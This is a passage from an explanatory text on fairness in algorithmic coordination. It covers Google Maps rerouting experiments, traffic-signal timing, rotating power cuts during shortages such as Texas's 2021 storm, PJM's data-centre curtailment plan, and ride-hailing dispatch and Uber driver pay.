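Critics objected less to the lost seconds than to the way Google made the decision. The conservative American site RedState headlined its article *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (Smith, 2026). In the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, *Googlova navigacija vas nalašč pelje po počasnejši poti* compared Google to a silicon god that had chosen whom to sacrifice.

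In Google's account of the experiment, Arora and Kreidieh do not say whether the company told drivers about it, informed the cities or asked for the cities' approval. Drivers and cities may have known or agreed, but a reader can't tell from this account.

Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, notes that the study was a one-off and that users could still choose another route. That choice protects drivers only if the app shows an accurate time for each option. A driver who trusts the top recommendation has no reason to check the others and won't learn that Google changed the ranking to help someone else.

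"Sacrifice" is a strong word for a route that takes almost the same time, but drivers may still need to consent to it. Cornacchia and colleagues wrote that large experiments on real roads would require drivers' explicit consent and coordination across the city.

Consent from app users would not cover everyone affected, because a switchback experiment changes traffic for the whole city, including drivers with no app and families who live beside the alternative roads. Google could hardly have asked each of them, but it could have announced the experiment, let users opt out, and asked each city to approve the list of roads. Telling people needn't have ruined the experiment, since drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam often followed longer routes when an app openly explained why.

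### Why models promise more

In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (2016), Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central system that chose routes with varying concern for the social good. They found that a moderate level of concern was enough to save significant time. In other models mentioned earlier, the possible saving was 1 to 4 per cent of total travel time in several networks, and as high as 13 per cent in a few cases. Google's 0.7 per cent is well below most of these.

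The main reason is that Google attempted much less. A model of the system optimum can reroute every car and impose long detours on some drivers. Google changed only a small share of trips, around a limited number of bottlenecks, where an alternative was nearly as fast. It also had no control over drivers who didn't use Google Maps. The experiment tested the part of the possible gain that requires slowing individual drivers only slightly, so it doesn't show that the larger estimates are wrong.

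Headline percentages can also differ because researchers divide the time saved by different totals. If a 30-minute trip includes 10 minutes of delay, saving 13 seconds shortens the trip by 0.7 per cent but cuts the delay by 2 per cent.

Going further would require more drivers to accept real losses, which many refused to do in the trials in Enschede, Helsinki and Amsterdam. We can't tell from Google's result how many people would agree to help others, because drivers may not have known that this was the purpose. But unlike a model that assumes full obedience, the result already accounts for people who ignored the advice, since Google compared whole cities on days with and without the altered recommendations.

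### When faster roads attract more drivers

Most models also assume that the number of trips stays the same. If a coordinator makes a road faster, some people who used to avoid the rush hour may start driving then. Others may switch from the train to a car or take a job farther away.

In the detour example, induced demand could remove the entire gain. Suppose another 250 people stay at home when the direct road takes 20 minutes, but will drive if it takes any less. The coordinator diverts 250 drivers, the direct road speeds up, and the newcomers fill it until the trip takes almost 20 minutes again. The 750 drivers who stayed on the direct road save almost no time, and the 250 on the detour still lose 10 minutes each. The newcomers gain very little, because they were almost indifferent between driving and staying at home.

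That is an extreme case, and a road that lets more people travel can be useful even if it doesn't get faster. But an experiment that turns the change on and off from day to day would miss much of this effect. Few people will change jobs, or even their departure time, because a road is 2 per cent faster every other day. If Google made the change permanent, people would have time to adjust.

Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the method could cut emissions by thousands of tons per city each year, but extra trips would reduce that benefit. Rerouting alone gives new drivers no reason to stay off the roads. New York's congestion charge discourages some extra trips, because anyone who returns to the faster roads in the zone has to pay. Even there, part of the early gain in speed faded.

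### Who waits at the traffic lights

Traffic signals raise the same conflict over much shorter periods. Google's Project Green Light already uses AI to adjust city signals, and Arora and Kreidieh suggest extending their experimental method to signals that respond to changing traffic. The results of such a test will depend on whose waiting time it includes.

Suppose a main road carries 36 cars a minute, and one car a minute arrives from a side street. Letting the side street go means stopping the main road for 20 seconds. Twelve cars stop for an average of 10 seconds each, so every interruption adds 120 car-seconds of delay, ignoring the time the queue takes to clear.

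If the side street gets a green light every T seconds, cars there wait T/2 seconds on average. With K as the cost of one interruption and a as the number of side-street cars arriving per second, the total delay per second is

K/T + aT/2.

As the lights change less often, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when T = √(2K/a). Here K is 120 and a is 1/60, so the side street gets a green light every 120 seconds.

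If only one car arrives from the side street every four minutes, the best interval doubles to 240 seconds. Drivers on quieter streets may have to wait longer because stopping the main road for them helps fewer people.

Pedestrians can do even worse. If the controller counts only vehicles, a person waiting to cross adds nothing to the total delay, and the lights may not change until a car arrives. Counting each pedestrian the same as a car helps but doesn't remove the problem. If one person a minute wants to cross and needs the main road to stop for 40 seconds, twice as many cars stop as in a 20-second stop, and each waits twice as long. Each interruption adds 480 car-seconds of delay, so a controller that minimises total delay will make pedestrians wait up to four minutes.

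The Broadway closure in Manhattan involved a similar trade-off, with faster northbound taxis but slower trips on some crosstown streets.

A city can set a maximum wait. In the first example, a limit of 60 seconds would cut the average wait on the side street from 60 seconds to 30. It would raise the combined delay by 25 per cent, but the average driver on the main road would lose less than two seconds.

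## Who loses power when the grid runs short

Most of the arguments so far concern small losses, such as a minute or two at a red light or ten minutes on the detour. A household that loses its heating on a freezing night may be in danger by morning, so power cuts test whether those arguments still hold when people lose something they can't safely go without.

### How a utility decides which circuits to switch off

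Generators have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 60 cycles per second in North America. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery. That deepens the shortage and can black out a whole region for days.

A grid operator facing a shortage usually turns first to its demand-response programmes. If that isn't enough, it orders load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the whole grid from failing. Each local utility must make its share of the cut by switching off circuits. One circuit can supply hundreds or thousands of homes and businesses, which all lose power together.

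Utilities try to keep power on for circuits that supply hospitals, fire stations and water plants, and to rotate the cuts among the rest. Everyone who shares a circuit with a hospital keeps power too. Someone on an ordinary circuit who depends on a breathing machine at home may lose power.

### Twelve hours for one circuit or three hours for four

Suppose a city has four circuits that use equal amounts of power, and the utility has to keep one off throughout a 12-hour shortage. An hour without power does 100 units of harm on the first circuit, 110 on the second, 120 on the third and 130 on the fourth. A coordinating AI that minimises total harm will keep the first circuit off for all 12 hours, which does 1,200 units of harm. Turning each circuit off for three hours instead does 1,380 units, or 15 per cent more.

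The first circuit would also lose power in every later shortage. A small error in the estimates could put the wrong people in that position. If an hour without power on the first circuit does 111 units of harm, the utility should have cut power to the second instead.

But this sum treats the twelfth hour without power as no worse than the first. A house stays warm for a while and then becomes dangerously cold. Food in a closed fridge keeps for about four hours, and medical equipment works until its battery runs out. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the hours without power, so that two hours are four times as bad as one:

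| Plan | Time off for circuits 1 to 4 | Total if every hour is equally bad | Total if harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First circuit only | 12 h, 0, 0, 0 | 1,200 | 14,400 |
| Equal turns | 3 h each | 1,380 | 4,140 |
| Adjusted turns | 3 h 25, 3 h 06, 2 h 51, 2 h 38 | 1,367 | 4,101 |

Equal turns now do less than a third as much harm as leaving the first circuit dark. The adjusted turns do the least total harm, and they differ from equal turns by less than half an hour. So a coordinator that minimises total harm will rotate the cuts without a separate fairness rule, as long as its objective function counts long blackouts properly.

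Leximin, the rule that puts the worst-off first, leads to the same adjusted turns if every hour is equally bad, because each circuit then suffers about 342 units of harm. Someone who cares only about the total and someone who cares most about the worst-off can therefore agree on the rota.

Equal turns still beat a 12-hour blackout on the first circuit if harm grows with any power of the hours above about 1.1, not just the square. In the detour example, harm had to grow with about the fourth power of a trip's length before the option with the lowest total harm spared everyone. The case for sharing the burden is much stronger here because an hour of darkness can be moved from one circuit to another with so little loss.

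Rotation also adds harm, because some harm comes from the interruption itself. A factory may lose a whole batch of work in a one-minute cut. If every interruption added 100 units of harm, four three-hour turns would add 400, but 24 half-hour turns would add 2,400. The best turns are therefore only as short as they need to be to keep homes safe.

The same arithmetic shows when to exempt a hospital. If the fourth circuit serves a hospital and the utility exempts that circuit, the other three are off for four hours each. With harm growing as the square of the hours off, the total harm is 5,280. Equal turns for all four circuits would do more harm than that if the hospital circuit's hourly figure were above about 257, roughly twice that of an ordinary circuit. A hospital would normally exceed that figure easily, though its backup generators narrow the margin.

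Exemptions also leave fewer circuits to rotate. If the utility had to keep three of the four circuits off, and the fourth served a hospital, the other three would have no power for all 12 hours. Many Texas utilities faced this problem in February 2021, when the required cuts were too large for them to rotate the outages.

The hourly figures need as much scrutiny as the formula. A utility that based them on what residents would pay to avoid a blackout would get lower figures for poorer areas. Under the square rule, if one circuit's hourly figure were a third of another's, it would be off for three times as long. The coordinator sent lower earners on the detour for the same reason when it counted dollars, but a blackout has more serious consequences than a detour.

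### What satellites recorded in Texas

Winter Storm Uri cut power to more than 4.5 million customers in Texas between 14 and 18 February 2021 and caused an estimated 250 deaths. Utilities generally publish outages by county, which can hide large differences between neighbourhoods. Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images to look more closely:

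1. They compared the four nights of 15–18 February with images from the previous 13 months. Each pixel was about 450 metres across.
2. They removed cloudy pixels and moonlit nights, then corrected for snow, which made Texas look twice as bright as usual despite the blackouts.
3. They counted a pixel as having lost power if it was at least 1.6 standard deviations darker than normal. They chose that threshold because it best matched the outages reported for each county.
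4. They combined the results with census data for small areas that usually have fewer than 2,000 residents.

The estimates closely matched the local utility's figures for different parts of Austin. In Houston, voltage sensors confirmed an outage in 89 per cent of the places the method marked as dark, but the method missed about a quarter of the places that lost power.

On average, 18 to 19 per cent of people in predominantly white areas lost power, compared with 33 per cent in the areas with the largest minority populations. Across their analyses, Shah and colleagues estimate that minority areas were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power. A University of Houston survey they cite found a smaller gap, with 72 per cent of Black and Latino respondents and 66 per cent of white respondents reporting an outage.

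Between 22 and 24 per cent of residents lost power at every income level, but with race, county and other differences held constant, the odds of an outage rose by about 8 per cent for every extra $10,000 of median household income. Race made little difference in poor areas. In the richest areas, the predicted chance of an outage was 30 to 35 per cent where residents were mostly white and 70 to 80 per cent where most belonged to minorities.

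These results don't fit the idea that utilities simply cut off the poor first. They also don't show that anyone chose circuits by race, since a circuit that a utility switched off looks the same from above as one that failed in the storm. The estimated effect of race changed substantially when the researchers compared areas within the same county, so part of the gap reflects which counties the blackouts hit hardest. Shah and colleagues suggest that older underinvestment, poor maintenance or the way the state's grid operator divided the cuts could each have contributed.

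Sparing critical facilities explains little of the gap. Texas law gives priority to areas with hospitals, police and fire stations, or water treatment plants, but having at least one of these reduced an area's odds of losing power by only 16 per cent.

The satellite passed once a night, so it couldn't record how long each blackout lasted. An area that was dark for only 40 minutes, but during the pass, looks the same as one that was dark all night. By the reasoning in the four-circuit example, that difference matters more than how many areas lost power. Only the utilities' switching records could show whether the utilities rotated the cuts where they could.

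### Dividing power among households

Utilities with remote switches at each home could ration power more precisely than by cutting off whole circuits. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) studies how to do this in places where demand regularly exceeds supply. In its model, each household needs a fixed amount of power and gets no benefit from less. The coordinator chooses which households have power at each moment, and each household cares only about its total time with power.

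In one example, three households need 2 kilowatts each and the station can supply 4. The first and third have their own lines to the station, but the second gets its power through the first. Under leximin, the first household always has power, while the other two take turns and have it half the time. The first household is better off only because of its place on the network. Switching it off wouldn't help the second, which would also lose power.

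Fairness doesn't reduce the total hours of power in that example, because two households would be on at any moment even if the coordinator left the third permanently dark. It can reduce the total when some households need more power than others. Suppose two small homes need 1 kilowatt each, a larger one needs 2, and the station supplies 2. Keeping both small homes on all day gives 48 household-hours of power. Leximin gives each of the three homes 12 hours, or 36 in all. The price of fairness, the share of the best total that a fair plan gives up, is 25 per cent.

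If the utility measures success in kilowatt-hours instead, the fairer plan loses nothing, because the station delivers 48 kilowatt-hours under both plans. A utility that reports how much it loses by choosing fairness should therefore state which measure it used.

Finding the best plan for the worst-off household can take too long to be practical. Hartman and colleagues proved that even deciding whether every household can have power at least half the time is NP-hard. But for networks that branch out from the station without loops, they found a method that runs in a reasonable time and gets as close to the leximin plan as the utility wants. A utility with such a network therefore has a weak excuse if it ignores fairness because the calculation is hard.

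The model assumes steady supply and demand and treats all hours alike. Hartman and colleagues argue that home batteries make these assumptions more realistic, since a household can store power for later. But a family without a battery may get little use from 12 hours of power that fall mostly at night.

### Which line the crews repair first

After a storm, repair crews may be the scarce resource. In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) simulated the first 24 hours after a disaster on a standard test network with 33 connection points. Six broken lines divided the network into seven areas, and ten workers were available to repair the lines. The cost of each plan included $2,000 for every megawatt-hour that customers needed but didn't get.

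The cheapest plan sent crews first to the lines whose repair would restore the most power. One small area with no generation of its own waited 17 hours. Its residents could suffer as much as anyone else, but they used less electricity, so leaving them without power added less to the cost. A formula that prices every megawatt-hour equally therefore favours places that use more electricity.

When Mao and colleagues put the worst-served customers first, crews repaired the line to those customers' area earlier, and its blackout lasted 10 hours. Part of another area had deeper power cuts in the evening as a result. The total cost rose by 52 per cent, but it was small to begin with and consisted largely of charges for missing power. The price of fairness, meaning the fall in the total power that customers received, was only 5.8 per cent.

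A less ambitious plan cost 8.6 per cent more than the cheapest and closed about two-fifths of the gap in service for the worst-served customers. A stronger preference for equality didn't always cost more. One intermediate setting raised the cost by 88 per cent, well above the increase under the plan that gave the worst-off absolute priority. This happened because the fairness formula includes the share of each place's needs that is met, but not the amount of power required to meet it. A city would do better to compare several repair plans than to choose a degree of fairness in the abstract.

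Mao and colleagues also tested giving priority to vulnerable residents. Once a line was working, the utility could often protect them by dividing the available power differently, without changing the repair schedule. But the vulnerability scores were random numbers, so the simulation shows only that such a policy can work on this network. Real neighbourhoods may offer fewer chances to shift power this way.

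Making repairs fairer may sometimes also reduce the total demand that goes unserved. Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems*, simulated five repair crews, each with its own territory. Assigning every fault to the nearest depot gave one crew 116 faults and another 58. Redrawing the territories to balance the expected work narrowed the range to between 86 and 95 faults per crew. The share of demand that went unserved over 30 days fell from about 12 per cent to 2 per cent.

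The sixfold drop in unserved power is hard to explain, because the longest wait fell only from 4.55 hours to 4.43. It is safer to conclude that a plan that overloads one crew can be both unfair and wasteful.

A review by de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, found that few studies of local grids calculate the price of fairness. Any such price usually falls on the network company as higher operating costs, but customers in well-placed locations can also lose some of their advantage. A city should therefore ask who loses under a fair plan as well as how much the plan costs.

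### The thermostats that customers could not override

Demand response avoids many of these problems because customers volunteer for it, but it can be unclear how much they have consented to. On a hot day at the end of August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy took control of the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado. They had enrolled, in return for rebates, in a programme to reduce air conditioning when power was short. Customers who tried to turn their cooling back up could not override the setting.

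There is a good case for what Xcel did. Its customers had agreed in advance and been paid. Raising the temperature in 22,000 homes is also much less disruptive than switching off whole circuits, because lights, fridges and medical equipment keep working. If each air conditioner used 1 kilowatt less on average, the programme would free 22 megawatts without cutting off anyone's power.

The reduction is also dependable because customers can't override it. Like a driver on the detour, a customer in a hot house gains by not cooperating, and with an override would turn the cooling back on at the worst time for everyone else. If half the customers did this, the utility would get 11 megawatts instead of 22 and might still have to cut off a circuit.

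But agreeing to a warmer house doesn't mean agreeing to lose control of its temperature. Someone who expects to be able to override the setting may enrol even with a baby or an elderly parent at home. The rebate is also the same for an empty house as for one with a sick person in it. A clause in the terms and conditions may settle the legal question, but it is poor evidence that customers understood the risk.

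A utility could offer two contracts, one that pays less but lets customers override the system and one that pays more without an override, and explain the difference in a single sentence when people sign up. Even the second should have a maximum indoor temperature and an exemption for medical need. These limits would slightly reduce the grid's flexibility, but they would stop the programme from relying on people who can't safely provide what they have promised. They would also protect people who joined mainly because they needed the money.

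### New data centres and existing homes

The largest current dispute over who should lose power first concerns data centres. PJM operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern American states and Washington, D.C. It expects demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of those coming from data centres, according to the American Public Power Association.

On 13 August 2026, PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, to approve a rule for large customers. The rule would let them connect before there was enough generation to supply them, provided they used less when power ran short. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that the rule would cover new sites of at least 50 megawatts. One such site can use as much power as about 40,000 average American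 homes.

Owners could avoid the cuts by paying for new generation. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that PJM would reduce only the part of a site's demand that new supply didn't cover. A 100-megawatt data centre that had paid for 60 megawatts of new capacity would lose at most 40. It could also switch to its own backup generators, according to PJM's (2026) summary of the plan. The cuts would come before PJM called on its existing demand-response customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the data centres would receive half the hourly rate PJM uses for demand response in a full emergency.

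The argument from harm is that a data centre with backup generators can keep working through a shortage that would leave a family without heat. Even a data centre without backup can often postpone some of its computing. In the four-circuit example, a data centre would be a fifth circuit with an hourly harm far below 100. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presented a lower risk of blackouts for residential customers as one of the plan's benefits.

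However, the label "data centre" is only a rough guide to how much harm a power cut would do. Some data centres run hospital records, emergency calls or payment systems. Backup generators often burn diesel, so cutting a data centre's power to spare distant homes can send fumes into nearby ones. A rule based on harm would take into account what each site runs and how long it can safely do without the grid.

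PJM's plan also relied on an argument about responsibility, since it treated new data centres differently from old ones. A company that chooses to connect during a known shortage has less reason to complain than a family that was already connected. But each megawatt an old data centre uses adds as much to the shortage as a megawatt used by a new one. Likewise, every car on Pigou's road causes the same delay, regardless of when it arrived.

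An electricity supplier had raised this objection a year earlier in stakeholder comments published by PJM (2025). It opposed placing burdens on new customers "based solely on their size and when they showed up". It predicted that such a rule would fail FERC's standards on discrimination, and that a voluntary version would not work because few large customers would accept less reliable power.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, its main reasons were that the cuts intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The decision left the matter largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

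The first reason is about who has the authority to decide, and it would apply even if everyone agreed that homes should come first. States regulate the companies that deliver power to individual customers. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains that PJM planned to assign cuts to zones and let states and local distributors decide how to divide them among customers. If one zone had 300 megawatts of new demand without new supply and another had 100, a 200-megawatt cut would take 150 megawatts from the first and 50 from the second. Whether homes in those zones kept power would depend on state rules and on what the local distributor could switch off.

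American law lets a grid operator treat customers unequally only if a relevant difference between them justifies it. A difference in how much harm a power cut would do seems relevant. The date of connection is a weaker basis, though it could matter if customers knew the terms in advance and had a realistic way to avoid the cuts. A plan that set priorities by harm, and applied them to old and new sites alike, would be easier to justify morally than one based on connection date, but owners of existing sites would lose a level of service they had counted on when they built.

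Within days of the decision, the federal government took the more limited step of issuing an emergency order that allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to use their backup supplies if necessary, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). Such an order can protect homes during one emergency, but it gives a company planning a data centre little idea of what to expect over the next 20 years.

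Texas had already adopted a lasting rule. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires new sites of at least 75 megawatts that connect after that year to be able to reduce their demand when the grid operator orders load shedding. The operator can also require large customers with backup generators to use them in an emergency. The Texas legislature could set a rule for the whole grid because that grid lies mostly within the state and largely outside FERC's authority. PJM would need cooperation from 13 states and the District of Columbia to do the same.

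PJM and other operators have since returned to FERC with new proposals. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study requests from large customers and new power stations together in a one-year review. Some of the other operators focused on flexible demand or on customers who bring their own generation. If new supply arrives with new demand, fewer emergencies will force a choice between a data centre and a home.

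The size of the problem is also uncertain. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of emergency capacity, but it could buy as little as 630 after utilities lowered their forecasts of large customers' demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A priority rule is useful even when forecasts are wrong, because it takes effect only if a shortage occurs. New power stations are harder to adjust, and other customers may have to help pay for them even if the data centres are never built.

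Cutting power to data centres first can only delay the choice between neighbourhoods. In a storm like Uri, which disabled power stations across Texas, the shortage could exceed all the power that large customers can give up. The utility would still have to decide which homes lose power and for how long.

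## Dispatch, delivery and emergency services

A company that matches drivers to customers takes a share of each fare, so it has a financial stake in who gets which trip and at what price, whereas a city earns nothing by keeping one street's traffic light red longer than another's. The company's drivers also have more at stake than someone sent on a detour, because they depend on the software for their income. Their interests often conflict with those of customers, who want low fares and a car that arrives at once.

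### How the software pairs drivers with riders

A dispatch system starts with a cost matrix, a table of how long each free driver would take to reach each waiting customer. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the system at the ride-hailing company Lyft and give this example, in minutes:

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 3 | 10 |
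| Driver B | 2 | 5 |

Rider 1 requests a ride moments before Rider 2. If the software immediately sends Rider 1 the nearest driver, B, only driver A is left for Rider 2, and the two pickups take a total of 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 takes 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

To find such matches, Lyft collects requests for a few seconds and assigns them together. The software gives each possible rider-driver pair a weight, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total weight, using each person at most once. If the weight is a large constant minus the pickup time, this minimizes total pickup time. The Hungarian method, published in 1955, finds the best set without trying every combination.

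Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* illustrates the same idea with two riders whose waits change from 2 and 9 minutes to 4 minutes each. The company says it aims to reduce "the average wait time for everyone", but one of the two riders now waits twice as long. Few riders would object, since the extra wait is two minutes and they may benefit next time.

The best match also depends on where the trip leaves the driver. Suppose a $10 trip ends where a driver can expect to earn another $15 in the next hour, while a $12 trip ends where the driver can expect only $8. The first trip is worth more overall. In 2021 Lyft adopted software that estimates these future earnings and updates them in real time. After switchback experiments in most of Lyft's markets, Azagirre and colleagues estimated that the software allowed drivers to serve millions more riders a year and raised annual revenue by over $30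 million. A similar change at the Chinese company DiDi produced gains of around 1 per cent, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), because its earlier matching software was already good.

Azagirre and colleagues conclude that riders, drivers and Lyft all benefited. That is plausible on average, since drivers who spend less time reaching customers have more time for paid trips. But the software estimates a driver's future earnings from the time, the place and local demand, without including what the driver has earned so far. A driver who has earned little that day therefore gets no priority over another in the same place who has earned more.

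### When one courier keeps getting the poor jobs

Suppose two couriers, Maya and Omar, work for the same delivery app. Every hour it receives two orders that take equally long to deliver, but one pays $12 and the other $6. Maya waits near the restaurants and Omar farther out, so their pickup times in minutes are:

| | $12 order | $6 order |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 3 | 5 |
| Omar | 6 | 6 |

Giving Maya the better order takes 3 + 6 = 9 minutes in all, while giving it to Omar takes 5 + 6 = 11. If both couriers return to the same places after each delivery, the software gives Maya the better order every hour. After ten hours she has earned twice as much as Omar for the same amount of work.

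The app could sometimes swap their orders. The last column below measures inequality with a common version of the generalized entropy index, which is zero when everyone earns the same.

| Hours with swapped orders | Maya's pay | Omar's pay | Total pickup time (minutes) | Inequality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $120 | $60 | 90 | 0.056 |
| 2 of 10 | $108 | $72 | 94 | 0.020 |
| 5 of 10 | $90 | $90 | 100 | 0 |

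Two swaps cut measured inequality by almost two-thirds and make customers wait about 4 per cent longer. The index squares the gaps between incomes, so the gap in dollars shrinks by only 40 per cent.

The company sets the couriers' pay, so it could also keep the fastest matches and pay $9 for each order, which would leave customers no worse off. A city that wants to compensate drivers on a detour has to introduce a toll or find the money elsewhere, but a delivery company already handles every payment.

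Maya might reply that she earned her advantage by waiting in the right place. A delivery app needs to reward that, or couriers would have little reason to go where the customers are. Her reply is weaker if Omar has no room to wait near the restaurants, or if customers farther out need a courier to stay near them.

### Fair pay over many trips

No single match can give Maya and Omar equal earnings, because one of the two orders always pays less. *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes judging fairness over many matches. Under its standard, drivers' incomes should be proportional to the time they are active on the platform, so someone who works twice as long should earn twice as much.

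*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of research on fair algorithms, describes a test of matching that considered the interests of both drivers and customers, using data from 1,462 ride-hailing drivers in an Asian city. The survey reports that this approach made drivers' incomes more equal and also shortened customers' waits. The fairer matches happened to leave drivers in better positions for later requests.

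In Omar's case, each swap adds two minutes because he always goes back to the same spot. In a real city, a swapped order could take him somewhere busier and shorten the next customer's wait. But software like Lyft's already plans for where drivers will end up, so lucky moves like this would help less. A company that adopts a fairness rule today should expect customers to wait somewhat longer.

Fairness sometimes need not reduce the total at all. *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* (Plaut, 2020) proves that software can choose the best total every time while ensuring that nobody would still prefer another person's history of matches after one match is removed from it. The proof requires that both sides of a match value it equally and that each match has one of only two possible values. Ride-hailing rarely meets the first condition, because a rider wants a short wait and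 a driver wants a good fare. In the courier example, only one assignment has the lowest total, so a company that insists on it can't use the matching to help Omar.

Newer work such as *HCRide* (2025) tries to balance fairness to passengers with drivers' preferences. The two can conflict sharply when drivers wait in a queue. UCLA Anderson Review explains that if drivers at the front may refuse trips, they hold out for high fares, and passengers who want cheaper trips wait too long. If drivers must accept every trip, one can wait two hours and get a low fare. Offering trips to the most recently arrived driver first would discourage holding out, but most people consider it extremely unfair, and drivers could cheat by leaving the queue and rejoining it.

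### When the company's revenue passes for the common good

The matching method works with any weights, and Lyft chooses its own. The company can choose weights that minimise waiting or weights that maximise profit, and either way it can truthfully say that it has found the most efficient set of matches.

The company's interests overlap with those of passengers and drivers. *Uber Stable* (2024) notes that most platforms put passenger satisfaction first because it goes together with revenue. A fixed commission also ties the company's income to the drivers'. Suppose the company keeps 25 per cent and a driver can take either a £20 trip or a £16 trip of the same length. The driver gets £15 or £12 and the company gets £5 or £4, so both earn more from the £20 trip.

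Now suppose the company sets the driver's pay separately from the fare, at £10 for the first trip and £13 for the second. The company keeps £10 from the first trip and £3 from the second, so it still prefers the first, but the driver is better off with the second. A report that counted only fares would show that the first trip was worth more to "the system".

The result also depends on whether the company counts drivers' time in the total. Suppose 100 drivers share 150 trips an hour, each paying the driver £10, so they average £15 an hour. The company then recruits 25 more drivers, and the average customer's wait falls by a minute, saving customers 150 minutes an hour in total. The new drivers add 1,500 minutes of working time an hour, but the number of trips stays the same, so average pay falls to £12 an hour. If the company doesn't pay drivers while they wait for a request, the extra time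 costs it almost nothing.

The newcomers may be glad of the work, even at £12 an hour, but the original drivers bear the loss. A company that measures only customers' waiting times will still report an improvement. *Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms* (2019) handles the conflict more openly by giving profit and fairness separate weights that add up to one. Customers and drivers could at least argue about those weights, as staff and volunteers did at the Pittsburgh food charity.

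### What drivers' own records show about Uber

Until 2023, Uber paid British drivers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. It then introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the effects with Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers. They used records of over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, which 258 drivers had obtained through their legal right to see their own data.

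The first question was what counts as working time. Uber counts only the time a driver spends on a trip or on the way to a pickup. A British employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and waiting for a request. After adjusting for inflation, the researchers compared average hourly pay in the years before and after the change, without deducting fuel, insurance or other costs:

| Definition of working time | Year before | Year after | Change |
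|---|---|---|---|
| Including time waiting for requests | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding it | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Together these figures imply that drivers' paid work fell from about 60 per cent of their logged-in time to about 53 per cent. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay, and Uber's definition hides them.

Uber had said that its share of fares remained stable. The average share did stay at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. Its share tended to be higher on expensive trips, so an average of the percentages understates its share of the total money. If Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £30 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, but it has kept £13 out of £40, or almost a third.

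Binns and colleagues estimated that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, so the pandemic may have affected the comparison. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers. Customers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 before tips. The difference included fees as well as the company's cut.

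Among 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change in Britain, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and the researchers found no clear difference in their hours or experience. The drivers whose hourly earnings rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered.

The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker than it first appears. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average. The model trained on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well, scoring 0.84, but the one trained on 2022 data failed completely for 2023. The model trained on 2023 data then scored 0.89 for 2024. Drivers' old knowledge no longer helped them predict pay, but the new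 system had patterns they could learn, although most drivers have far fewer trips to learn from than the more than one million available to the model.

The study can't prove that dynamic pricing caused the losses. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed at the same time, and many drivers at a workshop blamed heavy recruitment. The 258 volunteers are a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The finding about Uber's varying share is more secure because it follows from how the new system divides each fare.

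Uber responded, "We do not recognise the figures in this report." According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), it added that British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than they had a year earlier, and that each driver receives a weekly breakdown. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls. If 100 drivers earn £20 an hour and then 125 earn £17, the total rises from £2,000 to £2,125 an hour, but each driver earns 15 per cent less. Uber could answer the study much better by publishing hourly pay for all its drivers, counting the time they spend waiting. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, note that platforms routinely run controlled experiments but restrict outsiders' access to the results.

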